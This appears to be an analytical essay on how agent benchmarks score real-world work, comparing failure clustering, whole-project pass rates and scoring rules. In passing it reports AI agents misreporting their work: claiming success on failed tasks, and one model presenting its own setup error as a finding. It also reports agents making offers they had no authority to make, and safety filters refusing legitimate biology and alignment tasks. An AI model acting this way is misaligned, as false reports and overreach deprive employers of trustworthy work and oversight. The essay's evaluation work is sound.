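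Models differ in how well they keep information confidential, and those that leaked a lot on one half of the relevant tasks tended to leak a lot on the other half too. Random noise therefore doesn't easily explain why these differences don't follow the index closely. Stronger models still do better on average. The three strongest configurations failed 31% of the confidentiality checks, and the three weakest failed 48%. On all other checks, the three strongest failed 8% and the three weakest failed 28%.

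The result is still less secure than the two correlations suggest. It rests on 36 checks in 27 tasks, where human reviewers agreed with the grading model only 82% of the time, compared with 94% on other checks. The researchers also singled out this ability after looking at many others, although the gap held up in a test that accounted for this. It also held up when they left out the four models used to select the tasks, but when they left out two newer versions of those models as well, only nine models remained and the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. On a related measure, more capable models leaked private information less often, even among the 11 models that played no part in the selection. The index therefore probably predicts discretion less well than it predicts other work, but it may be more informative than r = 0.30 implies.

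### One missed requirement or a failed task?

A failed day in CoworkerBench is usually a near miss. Days average between five and six checks, and GPT-6.2 Astra's failure rates imply that it missed about 1.4 of them per failed day, as we would expect if a single hard subtask decided the result. On other benchmarks, agents fail more broadly.

In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in January 2026 on the 480 tasks in the original version of Mercor's test. Each task has about four criteria on average, and a model must meet all of them to complete the task. The best model at the time, Gemini 3 Flash, met an average of 39.5% of the criteria per task and completed 24.0% of tasks. If it had a 39.5% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it would have completed only 10% to 14% of tasks, even allowing for the many tasks with just one or two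 criteria. Its successes therefore clustered, as did its failures. It met no criteria in 40% of runs, and when it earned partial credit it met about half, so it was not typically just one criterion short of completing the task.

Failures also clustered across repeated attempts. Gemini 3 Flash solved 13.4% of the tasks in all eight runs (pass^8), whereas an agent with a 24% chance of solving each task would almost never do so. It solved 36.7% at least once, far below the 89% expected if all tasks were equally hard, and failed the rest in all eight runs. Newer models score much higher on the revised test, as the September results showed, so these figures describe how failures clustered, not what agents can do now.

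Small weaknesses matter more when a task has more criteria. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) grades 130 tasks from 35 occupations on an average of 35.6 criteria each. It groups the criteria into weighted chains that follow an expert's reasoning. An agent can earn partial credit for a task, but it earns a chain's weight only if it meets every criterion in that chain, so a correct conclusion earns nothing if the agent skipped the check behind it.

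Claude Opus 4.7, the best agent tested by May 2026, scored 45.9% on the harder half of the tasks, but this is not the percentage of criteria it met or of tasks it completed. If every chain had five criteria, for example, an agent could score 46% by meeting each criterion about 86% of the time.

Another JobBench figure suggests that few requirements are beyond every agent. When Li and colleagues pooled runs from different agents, 95.4% of the chains were passed by at least one run. This figure was bound to be high because they had kept only tasks on which the pooled runs passed more than 90%. It also doesn't show that any one agent could meet nearly all of the requirements together.

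### Are the missed requirements the important ones?

An agent might score 90% by getting everything essential right and skipping some polish. Wei, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OfficeTown*, using 406 tasks from simulated organizations and 4,836 criteria. Each criterion is classed as critical, major, minor or optional. Failing a critical one makes the work essentially unusable, and failing a major one makes it substantially less useful.

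GPT-6 Astra, the best model tested, was about as likely to miss essential requirements as cosmetic ones. By weight, it met 88.8% of critical requirements, 88.0% of major ones, 86.7% of minor ones and 87.5% of optional ones, although the last two figures are based on few tasks. About 98% of the criteria are critical or major, so nearly everything it missed was important by the benchmark's standard.

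An average score can be well above the share of usable results. GPT-6 Astra scored 88.4% when weighted by importance, but it fully completed 74.4% of tasks and missed at least one critical requirement on 20.8%. Its errors were still clustered within a limited share of tasks. The tasks have nearly eight critical criteria each, so if errors had occurred independently at its average rate, roughly 60% of tasks would have had a critical failure.

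Dividing the average shortfall by the share of tasks affected gives the average shortfall on those tasks. GPT-5.6 Terra, listed in this table, is a smaller OpenAI model.

| Model | Critical requirements met | Tasks missing at least one | Critical requirements missed on those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.8% | 20.8% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 76.5% | 53.3% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70.4% | 41.4% | 71% |

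Claude Opus 5.5 met fewer critical requirements than GPT-5.6 Terra but fully completed more tasks (50.7% versus 39.4%), because the requirements it missed were concentrated in fewer tasks. It is therefore the better model for a buyer who needs finished work, despite its lower average.

These importance levels are only a rough guide to value. About two thirds of the criteria are labeled critical, so the label separates essential from inessential work less sharply than its definition suggests. Experts assigned or informed some of the levels, and language models proposed others. Wei and colleagues also used a language model to grade the results and did not establish how well its grades match human experts' grades.

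### Tasks chosen because models failed them

The high failure rates in CoworkerBench partly reflect how the researchers chose its tasks. Software agents generated 3,354 candidates, a filter passed 510 to the researchers, and the researchers kept 100. At least one of four models had failed each of those 100 at least once, and all four had failed 46 of them. Agents would probably fail less often on tasks drawn at random from ordinary workdays. APEX-Agents has the same problem, because its experts could test draft tasks on leading models and revise them.

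This selection makes the pass rates a poor estimate of how often an agent would fail in a real job. It is less likely to have created the clustering, because dropping the tasks that every model solved removes the easiest ones, which should make the remaining tasks more similar in difficulty and weaken the clusters. The selection may also have been unfair to the four models used to choose the tasks, since they were tested on questions picked partly because they got them wrong.

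### How people did on the same checks

A check that professionals also fail may be ambiguous or too strict. Barres and colleagues compared professionals and agents on the checks that both faced. The professionals worked 186 days, 126 of them with an AI assistant.

| Kind of check | People | Average agent | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 69% | 95% | 98% |
| Organizational, other | 53% | 74% | 95% |
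| Discretion and fairness | 56% | 57% | 80% |

The average agent led by more than 20 points on the first two kinds, but its lead on discretion was too small to distinguish from zero. GPT-6.2 Astra was ahead on all three. So agents lose their usual advantage on discretion, but these professionals did not succeed reliably where agents failed.

The people worked under harder conditions, though. They were new to the company, and their clock ran eight times faster than real time, so their scores are probably well below what they would achieve in their own jobs. Their belief that they would have met most of the missed checks at work is weak evidence for this, because their estimates of their own scores were 27 points too high on average and unrelated to the actual scores.

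Faulty grading seems to explain little of the result. The researchers investigated 79 checks that people insisted they had met. The grader was right about 43 and partly right about 30, for example because the person had written to the wrong colleague or too late. It was wrong about two, and four checks were unfair.

### Hard checks and valuable checks

Reviewers judged whether CoworkerBench's checks were fair and realistic, but nobody measured how much damage the failures would do. A premature offer of airtime might lose a client, or the sales manager might approve it an hour later, and the day counts as failed in both cases.

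The researchers also asked five models to read some of the completed workdays without seeing the checks and judge whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of the five objected to fewer than 40% of the failed days. In the television task, they approved both days with the unauthorized offer every time. Their approval isn't good evidence that the checks are fussy or the failures harmless, because the models often overlooked the failure entirely, and three of the five were more lenient toward failed runs by their own model.

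The most common kind of failure may not do the most damage. In CoworkerBench, technical failures make up about 16% of the average model's failures. If each did ten times as much damage as an organizational failure, technical failures would account for about two thirds of the total damage.

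## How do agents score when the whole job must succeed?

CoworkerBench and APEX-Agents grade the requirements within each task, but a customer usually accepts or rejects the finished work as a whole. Several evaluations from 2025 and 2026 come closer to that standard by scoring complete projects, workflows, workdays or code changes. The best agents score from about 16% to 70% on them, and some of these scores have risen several-fold within a year.

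### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether an agent can replace a freelancer on an entire project. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025) for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company. The benchmark has 240 real projects in 23 fields, including 3D design, architecture, animation, audio and web apps. The projects came from 358 verified freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, or about $600 each, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a median of 11.5 hours of human work per project and a mean of 28.9.

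The agent gets the client's brief and input files and does the whole project itself. Human evaluators compare the result with a paid professional's work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good by a paying client's standard. The professional's work meets that standard by definition, so the index doesn't measure how often a second freelancer would match that work, though that rate would probably be below 100% too.

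When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects, or 6 of 240. In the July 2026 results, reported in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Early news reports put Fable 5 at 16.1% because the evaluators had graded only 218 of its projects by then. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the best rate today is probably higher.

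One client wanted a 3D model and photorealistic images of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than the ones earlier AI models made, but the prongs holding the stone looked crude up close. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing picture of the finished room, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures.

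AI judges tend to miss such problems. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models, for which human evaluators had found an average automation rate of 3.3%. On newer models, the judge estimated rates of 17.9% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% for Opus 4.8, while the human figures were 6.25% and 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. Checking a 3D project requires opening it in professional software and inspecting the geometry, which agents do poorly. Scores from benchmarks that rely on an AI judge for this kind of work may be two or three times too high.

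### Workflows, workdays and code changes

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) covers a wider range of office and technical work. More than 250 industry experts helped researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, collect over 1,000 tasks from 55 fields. The tasks have verifiable outcomes, so the score is a pass rate rather than a comparison with a professional's work. At the June launch, GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate at 24.0%, and Fable 5 scored 22.0%, according to the Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*. On the hardest tier, the average agent fully passed less than 1% of the tasks.

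By September, GPT-6 Astra had a reported score of 59.3%. The task pool grows over time, so the June and September figures may not cover the same tasks. The overall score also averages easy and hard tiers, so it could rise from 24% to 59% even if agents still failed every task in the hardest tier. Every leading agent had scored 0% in that tier, according to the Berkeley researchers quoted in The College Fix's *Far from human level*.

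The ranking of models depends on which jobs a test includes. GPT-5.5 was two points ahead of Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, but Fable 5 completed two and a half times as many freelance projects as GPT-5.5 on the Remote Labor Index. The agents' software and budgets also differed, so differences between the models may not explain the whole reversal.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis. GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 fields where the researchers expect the most capable models to be worth their price, such as chip design, law, finance and biology. It is not meant to represent the whole economy. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12% when the benchmark came out on November 1, 2026. By November 26, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 16.4%.

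These scores are low partly because GDPx gives no partial credit in law and finance by default. Some models' safety filters also block tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment. Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking that leaves out those three fields and allows partial credit, and they consider either ranking defensible. A biologist can't use an agent that refuses the work, but the refusal doesn't show whether the agent could have done it.

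FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept an agent's code change. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* says that more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. Grading combines hidden tests with a maintainer's rubric, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. A change can resolve the issue and still lose credit for breaking the project's conventions. In June 2026 the best model scored 51.8% on the full set of 150 tasks, according to TechStackups. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it.

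ORGWorld, like CoworkerBench, simulates workdays. Claude Fable 5.2 has a reported score of 69.6% on ORGWorld, compared with 57.3% on CoworkerBench. Barres and colleagues note that ORGWorld's simulated people follow behavioral scripts written in advance. Scripts make a workday easier to repeat exactly, but they may leave out some of the ways real colleagues surprise each other. The difference in scores doesn't show which simulation is closer to office life, partly because the CoworkerBench researchers deliberately kept tasks that models had failed.

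### Separate deliverables and whole projects

The same model can score very differently on separate deliverables and on complete projects. OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Each task asks for one deliverable that a professional has already produced, and other experts compare the two versions. *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of healthcare and finance work, reports that GDPval has 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public, and that expert graders rated 89% of the public tasks as well specified.

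*GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports that GPT-5.2 won or tied in 70.9% of comparisons with professionals. On the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.2 automated 2.5% of the projects. Both tests compare the model's work with a professional's, so the 68-point gap can't come from one test using human work as the standard and the other using an answer key.

In an O-ring model, a project's success rate is the product of its deliverables' success rates. If each deliverable were as hard as a GDPval task, it would take about eleven of them to bring 70.9% down to 2.5%. The bathroom project required a floor plan, furniture layouts and rendered images. Three deliverables at 70.9% each would give a success rate of about 36%, so multiplication probably explains only a small part of the gap. Most of the gap must come from the type of work, since the freelance projects include a lot of animation, audio and 3D design.

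Epoch AI measured both partial and full success when it gave six models 11 tasks based on its staff's own jobs, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. Epoch would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision.

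In November, Epoch tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for employees. Those two models had the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index, which averages many benchmarks, but they still weren't good enough to do this work alone.

The 65% doesn't measure how much labor the models save. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have met mostly the easier criteria, and that someone still has to find and fix the mistakes.

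Even a perfect score on a test of whole projects wouldn't show that an agent can do a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and concluded that the benchmarks' tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. A freelancer also has to find clients, work out what they want and respond when they change their minds.

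### One hard subtask, or many weaknesses?

On Epoch's own tasks, the low scores seem to come from many weaknesses. An agent that misses a third of the criteria is usually more than one subtask away from acceptable work.

Some of the failures look like bottlenecks. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set too low a limit on the length of their responses, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. That one setting made the main conclusion wrong, though a person could have corrected it in a minute.

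Missing tools might explain the earliest scores on the Remote Labor Index, but they explain the latest ones less well. In the July tests, each agent had a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a powerful graphics chip if it needed one. Fable 5 still failed on 84% of the projects.

An agent that has a program may not be able to use it well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%, taking about 75 minutes. Agents are getting better at operating software, but this could remain a bottleneck in design work for some time.

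新智元 reports that the freelance projects involve 72 file types, so unfamiliar formats are another possible cause. According to a reader's comment on the essay by Hong and colleagues, incomplete or malformed deliverables accounted for 35.7% of failures in the index's early results, and work below a professional standard accounted for 45.6%. Fixing every damaged or missing file would therefore still have left at least the quality failures.

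Strict grading lowers scores, but whether the lower scores are misleading depends on the buyer. A client who wants a ring can't use a design with badly shaped prongs, so it's fair to count it as a failure. But a lawyer might be glad of a nearly complete draft. For that lawyer, an all-or-nothing score leaves out most of the draft's value, and partial credit doesn't account for the time needed to find what's missing.

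Agents may also do worse in real workplaces because these contain a lot of irrelevant material. Experts who build a test environment usually include mainly the files the task requires. *WorkWorlds* (2026) gave agents everything that an employee in the role could see, and the share of criteria they met fell from 76.7% to 68.0%. If a job required meeting ten such criteria, and they were independent, the chance of success would fall from about 7% to 2%.

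Coordination with other people may also cause failures. SWE-CoWork, a benchmark of software work from November 2026, included a control in which agents received every requirement at the start. This reportedly did not raise the share of tasks they fully completed, though it should have helped if the main difficulty were collecting requirements or adapting to late changes.

The result is evidence that coordination didn't cause the failures on those software tasks, but it covers only one part of coordination. An agent that knows every requirement can still make a promise it has no authority to make, as often happened in CoworkerBench. An agent might also lose track of requirements in a long list as easily as it misses ones that arrive late, so the control may only replace one difficulty with another. CoworkerBench deliberately uses technically easy work, and most failures there were organizational.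 Coordination may therefore be the main limit when the technical work is easy but matter much less when it's hard.

### How Claude ported Bun in 11 days

Agents have finished some software projects far larger than anything in these tests. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines of code, and the port took 11 days with one engineer supervising. Sumner created Bun, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns it, so his account is not neutral. But the translated program works, and one of this size would normally take a team a long time.

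The engineer would have had to read about 49,000 lines a day to review everything, so most of the checking must have been automatic. A port is unusually well suited to automatic checking because the old program already defines most of what the new one should do. Bun's tests are largely JavaScript and TypeScript programs, which can run on either version, and Rust's compiler rejects many kinds of memory error before the program runs.

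Suppose a program has 1,000 components, and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time. Without tests, about 100 would be faulty. If tests catch 99% of the faults, and the agent redoes every component that fails until it passes, about one faulty component remains. This works only if the agent can eventually get each component right. An agent designing a ring has no comparable test for whether the ring looks professional, so it can't improve its work in the same way.

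The Remote Labor Index now includes a substitute for such tests. A second agent reviews each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first agent revises it until the reviewer approves it or the budget runs out. The Center for AI Safety says this improves results. But if the reviewer can't detect the flaws in a 3D model, it will approve the model anyway, as the automated judge often did.

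Agents often claim success on tasks they have failed, so their reports are a poor substitute for checking the work. In AutomationBench, a test of business workflows by the software company Zapier, an agent passes a task only if every check on it succeeds. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* cites an analysis of older models in which an Opus model claimed success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and a Gemini model in 91%. An employer who relied on those claims would learn of most failures only later.

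A human expert can also decide questions that tests don't cover, such as how to divide the work or whether a shortcut is acceptable. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You* describes a test by Upwork, a freelance marketplace, in which agents completed between 4% and 68% of the simplest jobs by themselves. Human feedback raised the completion rate but took much more time, and the agents still didn't succeed reliably across all the jobs. An expert supervisor therefore doesn't guarantee a result like Bun's when the work lacks good automatic tests.

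Passing the tests doesn't show that the new code is easy to maintain, which is closer to what FrontierCode's rubrics measure. The Bun port is also a single success, and companies have little reason to publicize failed ports. The port shows what Claude can do with strong tests and one expert directing it, but not how often a project of that size would succeed.

### Sudden jumps or steady progress?

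Scores for complete projects have risen quickly on benchmarks that have been in use for at least a few months. The table gives the best scores at two dates. "Epoch's staff tasks" are tasks Epoch AI drew from its own work.

| Evaluation | What the agent must match | Earlier best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | A professional's finished project | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) |
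| Agents' Last Exam | A verifiable outcome | 24.0% (June 2026) | 59.3% (September 2026) |
| GDPx | Grading criteria, all-or-nothing in law and finance | 12% (November 1, 2026) | 19.3% (November 26, 2026) |
| FrontierCode | Hidden tests and a maintainer's rubric | 51.8% (June 2026, first version) | 49.1% (November 2026, version 2.0) |
| Epoch's staff tasks | The standard for employees | No acceptable results (October 2026) | No acceptable results (November 2026) |

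Cognition changed the FrontierCode benchmark between the figures, so they don't show a decline. The two GDPx scores are less than four weeks apart, and the rise between them reflects the release of two new models more than a steady trend.

The sudden rise in the best score on the Remote Labor Index may partly reflect when models were tested. HRD's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reported in mid-2026 that the best score was still below 5% after six months. Soon afterward, the Center for AI Safety published results for three new models at once, and the record rose from 4.17% to 15.8%. One of the three, GPT-5.5, had come out in April. If the evaluators had tested it then and got the same result, the record would have passed 6% in the spring, and the rise would have looked more gradual.

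The test conditions improved at the same time as the models. The new runs had better software for controlling the computer, larger budgets and the reviewing agent. The Center for AI Safety gives no result for an older model under the new conditions, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 are easier to compare because they used the same agent software. Fable 5 completed 38 projects and Opus 4.8 completed 20. Fable 5 had a larger budget, $150 per project instead of $50, but mainly because it costs more to run.

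A steep rise in completed projects can come from gradual improvement on their parts. If a project has ten necessary parts and an agent does each correctly 69% of the time, it completes about 2.5% of such projects. At 83% per part, it completes about 16%. This improvement of 14 percentage points per part would produce the whole rise on the Remote Labor Index if its projects had this structure.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that abilities mostly improved continuously across many tasks, with little evidence of abrupt jumps in narrow groups of them. Gradual improvement on these smaller tasks is compatible with a sharp rise in completed projects.

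The length of a freelance project seems to have little effect on whether agents succeed. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates were flat or slightly higher on projects that took professionals longer, whereas METR's software tasks get harder for agents as they get longer. Agents can do some digital art or programming that takes a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music or trying out a real-time game, even when a skilled person could do it quickly. If missing skills like these block whole groups of projects, learning one could produce a real jump in the success rate. But even the best model had only 38 successes, too few to detect a modest effect of length.

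Epoch's staff tasks have a different limitation as a record of progress. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes how Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate some of his own work in February. The AI systems failed every task. By October, Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch began using it for that work and removed the task from the evaluation. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI can do, only tasks AI can't yet do will remain, however many Epoch has already automated.

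## How can a score give hard subtasks their proper weight?

Besides grading whole projects, benchmark makers can give hard subtasks more weight by grading each subtask and changing the rule that combines the grades. The table applies ten rules to the two agents from the opening example. Agent A succeeds on 99% of common subtasks and 20% of hard ones, which make up 5% of all subtasks. Agent B succeeds on 95.05% of each kind.

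| Scoring rule | Agent A | Agent B | Work it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 95.05% | 95.05% | Separate subtasks of similar value |
| Weighted average, hard subtasks worth half | 59.5% | 95.05% | Separate subtasks of unequal value |
| All of 20 subtasks right | 16.5% | 36% | Work that a single error makes useless |
| Geometric mean | 91.4% | 95.05% | Parts that partly make up for each other |
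| Harmonic mean | 82.7% | 95.05% | Parts that make up for each other poorly |
| Average of the worst 10% | 59.5% | 95.05% | Work where the hardest cases matter most |
| Average of the worst 5% | 20% | 95.05% | The same, with a narrower focus |
| Worst category | 20% | 95.05% | Known kinds of work that all need a minimum standard |
| pass^5 | 90.3% | 77.6% | The same request many times over |
| Average times safety, no rule broken | 95.05% | 95.05% | Work with actions an agent must never take |

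B ranks above A under seven of the ten rules, and A ranks above B only under pass^5. Each rule includes an assumption about how much harm a failure does and whether success elsewhere can make up for it, so the right rule depends on the job.

### Weights by price, time or importance

A weighted average is (w1 × s1 + ... + wn × sn) / (w1 + ... + wn), where s1 to sn are the success rates and w1 to wn the weights. If hard subtasks have a share w of the total weight, A scores 0.99 − 0.79 × w, and B scores 95.05% whatever w is. Suppose a hard subtask takes a person five times as long as a common one. Hard subtasks have 5% of the weight if all subtasks are weighted equally, but 21% if they are weighted by the hours they take, which lowers A's score to 82.5%.

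The survey by Xu and colleagues describes benchmarks that weight tasks by their worth or criteria by their importance. OmegaUse-OfficeVal, a test of office documents, weights tasks by recorded human labor time or by a proxy for their price. PRBench gives each criterion for a professional answer a weight from −10 to 10, and the negative weights lower the score for undesirable content.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 46 long tasks that agents do through a command line, such as repairing a robot's mapping software or reproducing a scientific figure. A program grades each subtask from 0 to 1, and the task's reward is the weighted average of those grades. The weights are equal by default, with more for the final goal when needed. Simple public checks carry little weight. Most of the reward depends on hidden tests with harder inputs, such as rotated images or missing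 values, so an agent can't get a high reward by handling only the examples it can see.

Every weighted average lets enough success on other tasks make up for any failure. When the weights are public, developers can focus on the most heavily weighted tasks, which helps customers only if the weights match the value of the work. Weighting by time gives short bottlenecks little weight. In an eight-hour day, a one-minute check of the account number on a wire transfer would get 0.2% of the weight.

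Another approach is to measure a final outcome that already combines the subtasks. In E-Commerce Bench, which Xu and colleagues also describe, an agent runs a simulated store for a year, and the score is the store's total assets at the end. The simulated market determines how much each decision counts, although the designers still chose how that market works.

### Requiring every criterion

An all-or-nothing rule gives credit for a task only if the agent meets every criterion. It suits O-ring work, where one failure can ruin the whole result, but only if none of the criteria are trivial. Adding ten minor criteria, each of which an agent meets 98% of the time, would cut the agent's score by about 18% if the errors were independent. Test authors can therefore raise or lower scores just by changing the number of criteria.

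A threshold slightly below 100% doesn't fully solve this. Li and colleagues count a task as solved at a reward of 0.95. If a task has up to 19 equally weighted pass/fail subtasks, an agent that misses one still fails. But an agent could skip a subtask worth 4% of the reward and pass, even if that subtask were the bottleneck.

A better compromise is to make only the essential criteria all-or-nothing. According to Xu and colleagues, Finance Agent v2 combines weighted checks with "dealbreakers", and FrontierFinance reports a separate pass rate for must-have criteria. This approach suits a job with a few bottleneck subtasks and many useful but optional ones, but it works only if experts can identify the bottlenecks before the test.

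### Geometric and other power means

Power means cover the ground between an average and an all-or-nothing rule:

M = (w1 × s1^p + ... + wn × sn^p)^(1/p)

This is the CES function from the O-ring discussion, with success rates as the inputs and p in place of ρ. An exponent of 1 gives the weighted average, 0 (as a limit) the geometric mean and −1 the harmonic mean. The right exponent depends on the elasticity of substitution between a job's subtasks, which nobody has measured for most jobs. In practice, p is therefore a guess about how well high success rates on some subtasks make up for low rates on others.

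These means are also too sensitive to success rates near zero. If A never solved a hard subtask, its geometric mean would be zero, the same as for an agent that never solved anything. Testers can avoid this by replacing zeros with a small number, but the result then depends on that number. A floor of 1% would give A a score of 79%, and a floor of 0.1% would give it 70%. The geometric mean also needs success rates over repeated attempts or groups of tasks, because with single pass/fail results, one failure makes it zero.

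### The worst share of tasks and the worst category

Financial analysts use conditional value at risk to describe the average loss in the worst cases, for example the worst 5% of trading days. Applied to a benchmark, it is the average success rate over the worst share α of the tasks. A tester ranks the n tasks from the lowest success rate to the highest and averages the first α × n:

(s1 + s2 + ... + sm) / m, with m = α × n

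Agent A scores 20% when α is 5%, 59.5% when it is 10%, 79% when it is 20%, and 95.05% when it is 100%. The rule suits work where the hardest cases cause most of the harm, or where a firm owes every customer a decent result.

But a high score on the worst tasks doesn't make an agent useful. An agent that succeeds on 25% of everything beats A on the worst 5% of tasks, 25% to 20%, even though it fails three quarters of the routine work. Averaging the plain average and the worst-5% score ranks this agent below A, with 25% for the uniformly poor agent, 57.5% for A and 95.05% for B.

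The worst-category rule groups tasks beforehand and scores a model by its lowest category average, which can change rankings. In *Claw-Eval*, GPT-5.4 passed all three attempts on 25.7% of tasks involving images, video or visual design, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 24.8%. Video was the weakest category for both models, and Claude Opus 4.6 led in it by 15.4% to 11.5%. But those percentages represent eight and six tasks out of 52, so the worst-category ranking depends on two tasks.

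The score also depends on how subtasks are grouped into categories. If a benchmark had ten categories, each with the same mix of common and hard subtasks, A would score 95.05% in all ten, and neither its worst category score nor the geometric mean across categories would show its weakness on hard subtasks. A developer could also raise a model's score just by merging a weak category with a strong one.

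### Why pass^k favors agent A

For a whole benchmark, pass^k is the average of each task's success rate raised to the power k: (s1^k + ... + sn^k) / n. When k is 5, it gives A 90.3% and B 77.6%, despite looking like a strict rule, because A almost always repeats its success on the common subtasks, which are 95% of the total, while B has a small chance of failing on any given subtask. The k-th root of pass^k is a power mean with exponent k, so it lies above the plain average, while the geometric mean lies below it.

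Pass^k is therefore a poor measure of progress on hard subtasks. If A's success rate on them rose from 20% to 50%, its plain average would rise by 1.5 points but its pass^5 by less than 0.2 points. Pass^k gives hard subtasks more weight only when each test item contains one. If every item were a complete twenty-part project and all attempts were independent, B would finish the same project twice in a row 13% of the time and A less than 3%.

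Pass^k is better suited to easy, repeated requests. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026. Models answer simple questions repeatedly and get credit only if every answer is right. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at just over 92%. When one correct answer was enough, the top twelve models scored between 99.3% and 100%.

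If each question had ten attempts and all the questions were equally hard, a model that was right 99.2% of the time would score about 92%. The 92% is therefore not the chance that a single answer is right, and scores with different numbers of attempts are not comparable.

Pass^k also detects problems that pass@k misses. *Claw-Eval* introduced failures or delays into up to 60% of the agents' calls to simulated services. The share of tasks that agents solved at least once in three attempts barely changed, but the share they solved all three times fell by up to 24 percentage points.

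### A safety score that multiplies the rest

*Claw-Eval* scores each attempt with the formula

safety × (α × completion + β × robustness), with α + β = 1

Completion is the weighted share of the task that the agent did. Robustness is the share of tool types that the agent got working again after an injected error, or 1 if there were no errors. Safety is set to zero if the agent breaks any of the benchmark's 125 rules about forbidden actions, which are spread over 86 of its 300 tasks. An agent therefore can't make up for a forbidden action by completing the rest of the task.

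An agent can avoid breaking rules by doing nothing. *Claw-Eval*'s main comparison injected no errors, so robustness was always 1, and the formula would give an idle agent a score of β. The agent still wouldn't pass the task, because passing requires a score above 0.75 and β was at most 0.5 in the variations *Claw-Eval* tried.

The multiplication also applies only within each task. The benchmark then averages over tasks, so one forbidden action in 300 tasks lowers the overall score by at most a third of a percentage point, whether the agent sent an unwanted email or deleted a company's records. On a pass/fail test, a safety term doesn't change the score of a task the agent failed anyway, so A's average would still be 95.05% if it deleted a client's files every time it failed a hard subtask.

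To count such damage, some failures have to score below zero. Suppose each failed hard subtask does enough damage to cancel out ten completed subtasks. Failed hard subtasks make up 4% of all A's work, so its net score is 0.9505 − 0.04 × 10, or 55%. B's net score is about 93%. PRBench's negative weights allow this subtraction, but somebody has to estimate the damage.

The grader also has to detect the violations. When *Claw-Eval* gave a language model the full transcripts and the grading code, the model missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the benchmark's combination of fixed checks and AI grading had found. When the model was also given the services' activity logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms.

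### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues avoid much of the problem by reporting several scores. They define twelve metrics, based partly on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. The scores in the table come from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which covers 15 agents.

| Group | What its metrics measure | Scores of the 15 agents |
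|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether outcomes, kinds of action, order of actions and resource use stay the same across runs | 0.69 to 0.84 |
| Robustness | How much success remains after tool faults, format changes and reworded instructions | 0.84 to 0.99 |
| Predictability | Whether confidence matches success overall (calibration), whether it is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination), and a combined measure | 0.43 to 0.84 |
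| Safety | The share of tasks without a violation, and the severity of violations | 0.77 to 1.00 |

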